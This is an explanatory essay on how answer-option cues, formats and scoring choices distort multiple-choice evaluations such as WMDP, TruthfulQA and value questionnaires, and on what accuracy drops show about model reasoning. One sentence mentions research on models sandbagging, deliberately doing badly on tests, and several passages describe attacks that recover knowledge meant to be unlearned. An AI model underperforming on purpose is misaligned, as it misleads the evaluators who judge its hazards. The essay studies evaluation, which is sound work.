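Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) found in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions. Someone who knew no biology and always chose the longest option would do almost as well as gemma-2b-it, a small Google model that scored 44.0%. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that the same rule scores 46%. The two figures may differ because the papers measured length or handled ties differently. Gemma-2b-it's score is therefore poor evidence that it knows much biology, although the model may not be choosing answers by length.

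Options such as "All of the above" are another cue because they are usually correct in this test. Gemma-2b-it chose "All of the above" even when it was listed first, with no options above it.

To find the questions that Gemma-2b-it really knew, Farrell and his co-authors asked each one with its four options in all 24 possible orders. The model got 172 questions right every time. When they showed it only the options, it still chose the correct one in all 24 orders on 39 of the 172 questions, and in at least 20 orders on 72 of them. Requiring a correct answer in every order therefore couldn't screen out cues in the wording of the options.

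### Two ways to remove the cues

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing text about biological threats from a model's training data would keep it from learning about them. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The *strong filter* removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training text. The *weak filter* did the same for most of the training, but in the last phase it restored documents that a classifier labeled harmless.

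The researchers made two new versions of the biology test to measure knowledge instead of test-taking skill. For the first, they showed three larger models the options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on 405 questions, whereas three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20. The researchers removed those 405 questions and kept the other 868.

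The second version, called *cloze*, has no list of options. The model sees the question followed by one possible answer, and the researchers calculate how probable the model finds that answer. They repeat this for all four answers and take the most probable one as the model's choice. Longer answers have lower total probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the total by another number below one. The researchers therefore average over the n tokens of the answer:

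score = (1/n) × sum of log P(each token, given the question and the earlier tokens).

They excluded 197 questions that make sense only with a list of options, such as those asking which of the four is worst, leaving 1,076 questions.

The table shows accuracy in percent on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, split into the 405 that the researchers removed and the 868 that they kept.

| Training text | All 1,273 questions | 405 removed | 868 kept |
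|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.3 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

(The paper gives 39.9% for the strong filter on all questions, but its results for the two groups work out to 39.3%.)

The strong filter lowered accuracy on the 405 removed questions by 24 points, compared with 8.5 points on the rest. If models answered the removed questions from length or style cues alone, filtering biology out of the training text should have made little difference. Many of these questions probably draw on biology, because a model that knows which option states a true fact can choose it without seeing the question. Removing them took out some genuine tests of knowledge along with the cues, and made the filter's effect look smaller. Cues probably still helped, since the filtered models scored well above 25% on these questions.

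The version of the test also affects how much knowledge the filters seem to have removed. On the 868 questions, the filtered models scored nine or ten points above chance, about half the unfiltered model's margin of 18, which suggests that some knowledge remained. On the cloze version they scored at chance, as if no measurable knowledge were left. But cloze scoring can miss knowledge that a list of options would reveal, because a model may have learned a fact and still assign a low probability to the official wording of the answer.

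Even the ranking of safeguards depends on the version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice version but slightly worse on cloze. They also attacked the filtered models by disturbing their internal activations, which raised accuracy on multiple choice but failed on cloze. The researchers suspect that the attacks taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

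Other findings depend less on the format. The filtered models resisted retraining on relevant scientific papers for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards did. To check whether the filtered models did badly only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on 98,764 such questions from another source. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, so the ten-point gap between them remained. This is good evidence that the gap comes from a difference in knowledge.

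O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite scientific papers to include errors, hoping that training on false biology would make the filtered models even less capable. Instead, it often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that reading text that resembled biology made the models better at exploiting cues in the tests. The rewritten papers may also have kept some correct facts, but a score that rises after training on misinformation is at least open to doubt.

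### When a model looks safer than it is

In unlearning experiments, researchers usually want a low score. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly used multiple-choice questions to test whether a method removes a capability. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) still treats low accuracy on WMDP as a sign that a model has "truly forgotten" the knowledge. But accuracy also falls if the model stops answering properly.

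*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested a model after RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts the model's internal activations when it reads hazardous text. On the biology questions, the model's accuracy was 14%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. But it gave a valid answer to only 37% of the questions, and the scoring counted the rest as wrong. It was right on 39% of the questions it did answer. Letter-probability scoring, which always produces a choice, gave an accuracy of 30%.

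The same model scored 14%, 30% or 39%, depending on how the researchers treated its missing answers. None of these scores clearly measures what the model knows. The 39% may be too high, because the model may have answered the easier questions, and the 14% mostly reflects its failure to answer.

The same problem can occur when a model answers with a valid letter. After Farrell et al. applied RMU to gemma-2b-it, the model answered A on 62% of the questions, up from 25%. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model that always answers A will score 25%, the same as a model that has forgotten everything and guesses.

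*Position* (2024) altered the options of harmless questions to see what sets off the disruption. The researchers replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2" and excluded questions it might correctly answer. An irrelevant option is easy to reject, so the swap should make a question easier, if anything, and the original model's accuracy did generally rise. After RMU, however, the swap lowered the model's accuracy by 28% across MMLU and by nearly 30% in college biology. Before the swap, the RMU model had done about as well as the original in college biology, so the virus's name stopped it from using knowledge it still had.

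Low scores on WMDP itself could have the same cause, because its biology questions are full of such terms. Refusals can add to the effect. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) removed the name of the subject from its prompts because including it made models more likely to refuse.

A perfect unlearning method wouldn't always bring accuracy down to 25% either. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people read 128 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. One asks which command changes the permissions of a file. The model in that experiment, Gemma 2 9B, began with an accuracy of 58%. If unlearning reduced it to guessing on the 108 hazardous questions and left its accuracy on the harmless ones at 58%, its new score would be

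(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 = 30%.

A model that falls to 25% on this test may therefore have lost harmless knowledge too.

Researchers often check an unlearned model by retraining it briefly to see whether the knowledge comes back. Cues in the answer options can make this check overstate how much knowledge returns. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, retrained models on facts other than the ones they tested. Among the cybersecurity questions on which accuracy rose, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other questions. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore have come from better guessing based on option length.

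The way researchers read a model's answer also affects measured accuracy. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), retraining an unlearned model restored its original accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of the four letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts. Retraining may have repaired the model's ability to name a letter without restoring as much knowledge as the letter-based result suggests.

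### Why a low score is weak evidence that a capability is absent

Suppose a model scores 80% on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and 40% after researchers replace every correct answer with "none of the above". A similar drop on a medical exam would cast doubt on the original score, but this one doesn't show that the model has only half the dangerous knowledge it seemed to have. The model may avoid "none of the above" options, or it may work out the right answer and then pick the nearest wrong one. Neither failure would stop someone from misusing the model, because they could ask the question without listing any options.

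A model can also recognize a correct answer that it is unlikely to produce on its own. One of the training methods that Sondej and Yang tried strongly prevented a model from recalling hazardous answers, but the model could still recognize them in a list. They consider recognition much less harmful. A multiple-choice test would have made this model look more dangerous than it was in ordinary use, though it would have correctly detected that some of the knowledge remained.

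Knowledge is also only part of a hazardous capability. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP doesn't measure the ability to use tools or interpret images, which real misuse might require. A model can use facts it didn't learn in training if someone supplies them. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. A low score on questions without such help is therefore weak evidence of what a model could do with web search.

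A model could also do badly on purpose. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) studied reordering the options as a check for this.

The evidence that a model lacks knowledge is stronger when it keeps failing under many different methods, especially those designed to make it succeed. The filtered models' low scores after long retraining are better evidence of missing knowledge than a drop caused by changing the options. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues say their attacks give only a lower bound on what a more effective attack could recover.

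Developers' decisions in 2025 reflected this difficulty. Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make such weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without waiting for proof that it was dangerous.

Other test formats could reduce the influence of the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, favor free responses that a second model compares with the official answer. They tried this on hard mathematics problems whose answers software can check exactly. Agreement with the exact grades, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for a small matching model and 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice. Asking the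 tested model whether each option was correct, one at a time, gave results between the two.

If a hazard test asked for free responses, models could no longer guess the answer by choosing the longest option. But a refusal would still look like ignorance unless researchers counted it separately. They would also have to leave out or rewrite questions that have several correct answers.

### Gaming a test of truthfulness

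TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In its multiple-choice version, the model must choose the one true answer from a list with several false ones. A high score suggests that a model is safe, so cues in the answer options that raise the score can make the model look safer than it is.

In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could reach almost 80% accuracy without the question. They analyzed 256 questions with two rules. The first eliminates any answer that would make another answer true, since only one can be correct. For example, one question asks whether water can be turned into wine. If "Jesus turned water into wine" were true, then "water can be turned into wine" would also be true, so the Jesus answer can't be correct. The second rule picks the odd one out, which in this example is the only answer that begins with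 "No".

Their decision tree applies both rules, keeps the smaller set of remaining options, and guesses among them. It would score 79.6% if it always applied the rules as Turner and Kurzeja did by hand. This figure may be slightly too high, because Alex Cloud later pointed out a logical flaw in the first rule. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules without seeing the questions, the tree scored 66.6%. Random guessing would score 22.4%.

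The benchmark's creators, Evans, Chua and Lin, soon responded with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), which pairs one true answer with one false one. They chose false answers that express the relevant misconception and, where possible, resemble the true answer in length and format. They explain that the original scoring calculated the probability of each answer separately, without showing the model the full list. Models could use the odd-one-out rule only when other researchers began to show all the options at once.

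Evans and colleagues argue that earlier results are probably still valid, because nearly all the models tested scored higher on the new version, whereas a model that had been exploiting the longer lists should have lost an advantage. This argument is weak because guessing earns 50% with two options and only about 22% with the original lists, so most models would score higher on the new version even if they had used some cues on the old one. Models' results on the two versions matched closely, which is better evidence that the cues hadn't changed their ranking much.

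The new version also has cues to the true answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to pick the true answer without seeing the question, and it reached 83% on held-out pairs. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reached 68.9% with only six features of the text, such as the number of words and the amount of hedging. Negations were the most useful. A quarter of the true answers open with one, compared with 6% of the false ones.

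*Judging by the Cover* also offers a cleaned set of 476 of the 790 pairs, on which those six features give 52.2% accuracy. The ranking of 14 open models stayed much the same on this set. But a set that is clean by one measure may not be clean by another. Chandak and colleagues trained a similar model on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag, and the model scored 93% without the questions, higher than the 87% on HellaSwag itself.

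These classifiers show that cues exist, but ordinary models may not rely on them. On MMLU-Pro, the Qwen model scored 23% from the options alone before it was trained for that task and 41% afterward. The risk is greater when developers train a model on a benchmark's own questions, because the model could learn the cues instead of becoming more truthful.

### Questionnaires about values

Some researchers give language models questionnaires to find out which values they express. The questions have no correct answers, so a model's preference for one answer position becomes part of the measured value instead of showing up as wrong answers.

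*GYROval* asked 20 models to choose between two acceptable courses of action in everyday situations. One of its two scales runs from obedience to personal freedom, and the other from religious to secular values. A model's score is the share of its choices that express personal freedom on the first scale and secular values on the second. The researchers always presented the options in the same order. In the 141 items where a simple text analysis could identify which option expressed the counted value, it was the second option 129 times (91.5%).

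A model with no values at all could therefore get a distinctive score. If it chose the second option 60% of the time whatever the content, its expected score on those items would be

0.915 × 0.60 + 0.085 × 0.40 = 58%.

A model that always chose the second option would score 91.5%, and one that always chose the first would score 8.5%. The 20 models scored between 55% and 84%. A preference for the second option could explain why they all scored above 50%, but so could a real preference for freedom and secular values. The second option was also slightly longer on average and contained more hedging.

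The researchers report no substantial order effects in a pilot study, but its records don't include the number of items, the models or the size of any effect. Their main result, that the models' ranking stayed fairly stable across topics, roles, languages and temperature settings, doesn't rule out order effects either. The options kept the same order throughout, so a model's tendency to favor certain positions could also have stayed constant and made the ranking look more stable.

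*GYROval* reviews earlier experiments that suggest this risk is serious. In these experiments, much of what looked like an opinion came from the layout of the question. Brucks and Toubia found that GPT-4 chose one position up to 91.67% of the time under some arrangements of the prompt. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave survey questions to 43 models and found that the models favored the letter A. After the team corrected for order and labels, the answers were close to random.

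Asking every question in both orders removes this error from the average. If a model ignores the content and chooses the second option 60% of the time, each value gains as much in one order as it loses in the other, and the score is exactly 50%. A model that supports each value in half the situations would also score 50%, but the flip rate, the share of items on which the chosen action changes with the order, can distinguish the two models. It is 100% for a model that always picks the second option and zero for one with settled views. The GYROval team plans to rerun some of its models in both orders.

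## What an accuracy drop shows about reasoning, and what it does not

Researchers who read a drop in accuracy as a sign of shallow methods rely on the *invariance argument* that a test-taker who can solve a problem should still get it right when only the options change.

### The best case for the invariance argument

The argument is more convincing when the question stem stays the same word for word, as in the medical study by Bedi and colleagues, because the model then has nothing new to work out. It is even stronger if researchers count only questions that the model can solve, as Kim and Jung did. GPT-5 picked a wrong option on about a tenth of the mathematics questions it had reliably solved, and those errors are hard to attribute to a lack of mathematical knowledge.

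Comparisons between models add to the case. In the experiment by Elhady and colleagues, which replaced a random option with "none of the above" (NOTA), two models with almost the same original accuracy lost different amounts. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74.7% to 54.9%, and the chat version of Gemma-2-27B fell from 74.8% to 61.9%. If NOTA just made every question a little harder, the two drops should have been about the same. Someone defending the argument could say that Qwen had worked out fewer of its original answers.

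But the same gap would appear if Qwen were simply less willing to choose NOTA. A drop can't settle the matter because it depends on several unknown quantities. Suppose a model solved a share s of the questions it originally got right, and got the others right by shallower means. After the alteration, it loses a share a of the solved questions and a share b of the others:

share of correct answers lost = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

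When Sánchez Salido and colleagues made NOTA the correct answer on MMLU, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 89% to 65%. Ignoring any questions it newly got right, it lost 27% of its correct answers. Under the invariance argument, solved questions stay right, so a = 0. If shallow methods also fail every time, then b = 1 and o3-mini had solved 73% of the questions it originally got right. But the drop would be the same if it had solved all of them and then failed to choose NOTA on 27%, or if it had solved none and its shallow methods had led it to NOTA on 73%.

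To interpret a drop in accuracy, researchers therefore need to know how often test-takers who solved the problem fail to choose "none of the above" (NOTA), and how often those who didn't solve it choose NOTA.

### How people do when the right answer is missing

Test writers have been wary of NOTA for decades. In 1989, Haladyna and Downing drew up 43 recommendations for good questions from 46 textbook passages. One was to avoid NOTA, according to Pachai's *Evaluating the use of 'none of the above' in multiple choice testing*.

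Studies of people fairly consistently find that questions are harder when "none of the above" (NOTA) is correct, according to Klapproth's (2025) review of earlier research in *Welche Rolle spielen Distraktoren in Multiple-Choice-Aufgaben für die Testqualität?*, a German study of test design. Klapproth cites DiBattista, Sinnige-Egger and Fortuna (2014), who suggest that test-takers only have to recognize the correct answer on an ordinary question but have to recall it when it is missing, which is generally harder. They also suggest that people who don't know the answer compare the specific options and choose the one that seems closest to right.

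Removing the correct answer therefore changes the task, even if the stem stays the same. Elhady and colleagues designed their test on the assumption that models would find it harder to detect that the correct answer was missing than to select it from a list.

In a 2007 experiment, Odegard and Koen had people read nonfiction passages and then answer questions about them. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* (Little, 2023) reports that people did worse when "none of the above" was the correct answer than on questions without that option, but not when it was a wrong answer. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the questions with "none of the above" had five options and the others had four.

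Little also describes a later experiment, run with two colleagues, that tested whether people avoid NOTA even when they know the answer. The researchers rotated trivia questions so that each one appeared in every format. People answered more questions correctly when they saw no options than when NOTA was the correct option, so at least some of them must have been able to produce the answer but failed to choose NOTA.

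In *Manipulations of Choice Familiarity in Multiple-Choice Testing Support a Retrieval Practice Account* (Jang, Pashler and Huber, 2014), students learned the English translations of Swahili words and then took a test with four options per question. The researchers randomly assigned the words to the different kinds of question. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Wrong options | Translation listed, no NOTA | Translation listed, NOTA wrong | NOTA correct |
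|---|---|---|---|
| Words the students had not studied | 88 | 80 | 85 |
| One studied word when NOTA was correct, otherwise unstudied words | 89 | 81 | 75 |
| The same, in a second experiment | 91 | 85 | 74 |
| All studied words | 77 | 72 | 65 |

The last row gives the cleanest comparison, because all the specific options were words the students had studied. Accuracy fell by 12 points when NOTA replaced the correct translation. In the two middle rows, the wrong options were also more tempting when NOTA was correct, so not all of the drop comes from NOTA. Adding NOTA as a wrong option also lowered the students' accuracy by five to eight points.

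Little's own four experiments found less harm from "none of the above" (NOTA) as a wrong option. Two tested people on trivia, and two tested students on their psychology course. Scores were 53% with NOTA as a wrong option and 56% without it in one experiment, and 64% and 68% in another. In the remaining two, scores were 68% and 66% both with and without it. None of the differences was statistically significant, although the combined trivia results are compatible with a loss of up to eight points.

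Little included a few extra questions on which NOTA was correct, so that people would not learn to ignore it. The psychology students were given only one such question, and its wrong options were especially tempting. In one semester 22% answered it correctly, and in the next 7% did, although guessing would have given 25%. The students were about as confident in their answers to this question as in their answers to the others, and they got about two-thirds of the others right. One question is weak evidence, but it suggests that a score far below chance, like GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% when NOTA was correct, doesn't have to come from an inability to reason.

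Klapproth's own experiment found much larger drops in accuracy. Each of the 128 students took one of three versions of a 30-question test of political and historical knowledge. Average accuracy was 75% without NOTA, 44% when NOTA was an option on every question and correct on 10, and 49% when it was correct on 20. If the questions where NOTA was correct and those where it was wrong were equally difficult, these averages imply about 54% accuracy on the first group and 39% on the second. This estimate is rough because the difference between the two NOTA versions was not statistically significant, but it goes against the idea that recalling a missing answer is the main difficulty. In the version where NOTA was usually wrong, it accounted for more than half of the wrong answers, so these students seem to have chosen it too often.

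Such mistakes may not be the only reason NOTA makes a test harder. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, a mathematical analysis of idealized tests, predicts that questions with NOTA will be harder than ordinary questions with the same content. When NOTA is correct, guessing should offset part of the extra difficulty.

Most of the human experiments tested memory for facts, so they don't directly show how often people reason their way to an answer and then fail to choose "none of the above" (NOTA). But whether test-takers calculated or remembered their answer, they have to notice that it is missing and then choose NOTA. If people often fail to do this, a drop in accuracy alone can't show that a model hadn't worked out the answer.

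### When it makes sense to avoid NOTA

If test-takers work out an answer and can't find it in the list, either NOTA is correct or they have made a mistake. Suppose their answer is missing from the list 90% of the time when NOTA is correct, and 10% of the time when another option is correct. If NOTA is correct in a share r of the questions, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is correct this time:

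P(NOTA is correct, given that the answer is missing) = 0.9r / (0.9r + 0.1(1 − r)).

If NOTA is correct in 5% of 1,000 questions, the solver's answer will be missing from the options on 45 of the 50 questions where NOTA is correct and on 95 of the other 950. NOTA is therefore right in only 45 of the 140 cases where the answer is missing, or 32%. If NOTA is correct in 25% of the questions, it is right in 225 of 300 such cases, or 75%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, and for a more reliable solver whose answer is missing 98% of the time when NOTA is correct and 2% of the time otherwise.

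| How often NOTA is correct in the test | Probability that it is correct now, first solver | Probability that it is correct now, more reliable solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 33% |
| 5% | 32% | 72% |
| 10% | 50% | 84% |
| 25% | 75% | 94% |

NOTA can be the best choice even if it has only a 32% chance of being correct. On a question with three other options, the remaining 68% might be spread evenly, giving each about 23%. Avoiding NOTA makes sense only if one of the others has a better than 32% chance, which requires almost half of the remaining probability. A near match can easily have that much, such as 57 for someone who has calculated 56.

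A test-taker who expects "none of the above" (NOTA) to be correct in 5% of questions may be sensible to avoid it, but that strategy fails on every question of an experiment in which NOTA is always correct.

People may bring such expectations to experiments too. In the trivia experiment with open questions, NOTA was correct half the times it appeared. Little considers this unrealistically often and suggests it may be why people avoided NOTA. One of Little's participants had the opposite expectation and reported choosing NOTA when unsure, because "Sometimes teachers only put it when it is the correct answer".

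This explanation fits weak models better than strong ones. The more reliable solver should usually choose NOTA even if NOTA is correct in just 5% of questions. A model that solves 98% of a test's mathematics questions has much less reason to doubt its answer when it isn't listed, unless it believes that NOTA is almost never correct. The calculation also shows only what would be sensible, not whether models weigh the odds this way. Expectations do seem to matter, though, since Kim and Jung's models picked far fewer wrong options when told in the prompt that there might be no correct one.

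### Task demands

Developmental psychologists face a similar problem with children. Babies of six to nine months can look toward an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. If researchers only asked babies to name objects, they would miss this knowledge. Psychologists use the term *task demands* for challenges in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, putting sums into word problems changes the task demands of an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

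Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding ways of testing 13 open models. In one test, they checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" than to "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They also showed models both sentences and asked which was more grammatical. Models generally did better by the first method, although both are meant to measure the same knowledge of grammar. The gap between the more and less demanding methods tended to be wider in smaller models, significantly so in the statistical sense for three of the four abilities tested. Models also showed abilities earlier in training when tested by the less demanding methods.

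In Hu and Frank's reasoning tests, choosing from a list was less demanding than writing out the answer. They did not test NOTA, but replacing the correct answer with NOTA takes away some of the help that a list provides. It also makes the model reject every specific option and then choose one that contains no answer. If this works like the demands they studied, weaker models should lose more accuracy. The evidence is mixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost far more than o3-mini on MMLU, but larger models did not consistently lose less in the experiment by Elhady and colleagues.

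Task demands could be used to excuse any failure. Researchers can test this explanation by making the format easier to handle without making the problems easier, and checking whether accuracy recovers. Tam and colleagues came close to this when they gave a small Llama model practice with NOTA. The recovery is good evidence that the format caused much of this model's drop, even though the practice also made it choose NOTA more often overall.

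### Do people reason any more consistently?

The invariance argument also assumes that people who reason give consistent answers when irrelevant details change. Studdiford and Lupyan tested this assumption in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (October 2026), giving 142 people and 46 language models short descriptions of everyday events. In one, the coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, since it isn't on the stove, and 79% of people answered correctly. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% answered correctly.

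Across all the scenarios in the main test, people averaged 71%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. The models tended to struggle with the same kinds of scenario as people, although the best models resembled people less because they avoided many common human mistakes. A second group of 70 people later retook some of the questions they had got wrong and often repeated their errors, so inattention can't explain all the errors. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that if such errors proved that models don't "really reason", they would prove the same of people, which they consider a dubious conclusion.

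Sceptics about model reasoning can accept these results, because finding the same errors in people doesn't show that the models were reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday situations. When they switched off parts of the models that responded to the particular objects in a scenario, the models' answers became less like people's. Switching off parts that responded to the scenario's abstract structure had much less effect. People can also recognise their mistakes, or use pen and paper when a problem requires strict logic. Some of the errors may not be failures of reasoning, because someone who reads about stew and a stove may reasonably assume that the stew is on the stove.

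The sceptics are right that human errors don't prove that models reason. But in the invariance argument, inconsistency is a sign that a test-taker isn't reasoning, and by that standard people often aren't reasoning either. Sceptics could accept this and say that people and models both reason on some questions and match patterns on others. They would then need evidence about particular questions, because a drop in a model's overall score can't show which of its answers came from reasoning.

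These experiments are only a partial parallel to altered multiple-choice tests, because they changed the scenarios and not just the options.

### Choosing NOTA without solving anything

A small drop in accuracy doesn't show that a model reasons well either. A model that has memorized 57 as the answer to the pencil problem can choose NOTA just because 57 is not among the options.

Test-takers may need little knowledge to choose NOTA correctly. In Jang and colleagues' first experiment, students chose NOTA on 85% of the questions where it was correct, but on a later test without options they recalled only 34% of the same translations. The multiple-choice test had not made them forget, since they did about as well on words that had not appeared in it. So for at least half of the words, they had correctly chosen NOTA but could not produce the answer later. They probably noticed that none of the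 options came from the list of words they had studied.

That became harder when one of the wrong options was a word they had studied. Accuracy fell to 75%, and students chose the familiar word on 20% of the questions. Otherwise, they could reject it by remembering which Swahili word it translated, a strategy the researchers call *recall-to-reject*. In line with this, students later remembered these translations better than those they had not been tested on (36% against 28%). They had again ruled out an option from memory, without reasoning about the problem.

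Mistakes can also earn credit. Someone who thinks a box holds 10 pencils will calculate that Mia has 45 left. Since 45 isn't an option, they may choose NOTA and get the point. Klapproth mentions a related objection, that people who don't know the answer tend to choose NOTA and get credit for it.

Asking test-takers who choose NOTA to write down the missing answer would catch the person who calculated 45. Little and colleagues asked half of their participants to do this in the earlier trivia experiment. But a model that had memorized 57 could still write it down. No change to the options can separate this model from one that calculates 57, because both compare the options with the same number. Changing the stem so that each box holds 13 pencils can separate them, because the answer becomes 63 and remembering 57 no longer helps.

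### Which controls would help

A failure on an altered question is better evidence of a shallow method if models that solved the original by reasoning rarely fail the altered version. Suppose a model reached 80% of its correct answers by reasoning and the other 20% by a shallower method. If it then fails on 5% of the questions it had reasoned through and 60% of the others, each failure has a 75% chance of coming from a question it had answered by the shallower method. If it instead fails on 30% of the questions it had reasoned through, because it is biased against choosing "none of the above", that chance falls to 33%.

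Researchers can estimate how often this happens by first asking the questions without options. If a model gives the correct answer but then fails to choose NOTA when that answer is missing from the list, the problem lies in how it handles the options. Telling the model how often NOTA is correct would mean it doesn't have to guess the rate from experience with ordinary exams, though it might not use the information well.

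For each kind of alteration, the table lists the main alternative to a shallow method as an explanation of the result, and the controls that could help tell the two apart. When the stem is hidden, the result to explain is a high score rather than a drop.

| Alteration | Shallow route it blocks | Main rival explanation | Useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the options | Position habit; memory of the letter | Random variation between runs | Repeated runs in the original order |
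| NOTA as the correct answer | Recognizing the wording of the correct answer | Reluctance to choose NOTA; a defensible second-best answer | NOTA as a wrong option on other questions; a stated rate at which NOTA is correct; questions checked by experts |
| Deleting the correct answer | Choosing the least bad option | Belief that one of the options must be right | A clear instruction to decline if no option is correct; the same permission on unaltered questions |
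| Adding wrong options | Lucky guesses; elimination | More chances to make a mistake; a longer prompt | Correction for guessing; irrelevant text of the same length; clearly wrong options on questions solved in the free-response format |
| Hiding the stem | Every method that needs the stem | Using knowledge to infer the hidden question | Comparing the model's guess at the question with the original |
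| Hiding the options | Guessing, elimination and cues in the options | Several acceptable answers; strict grading | Questions with only one correct answer; human checks of the grading |
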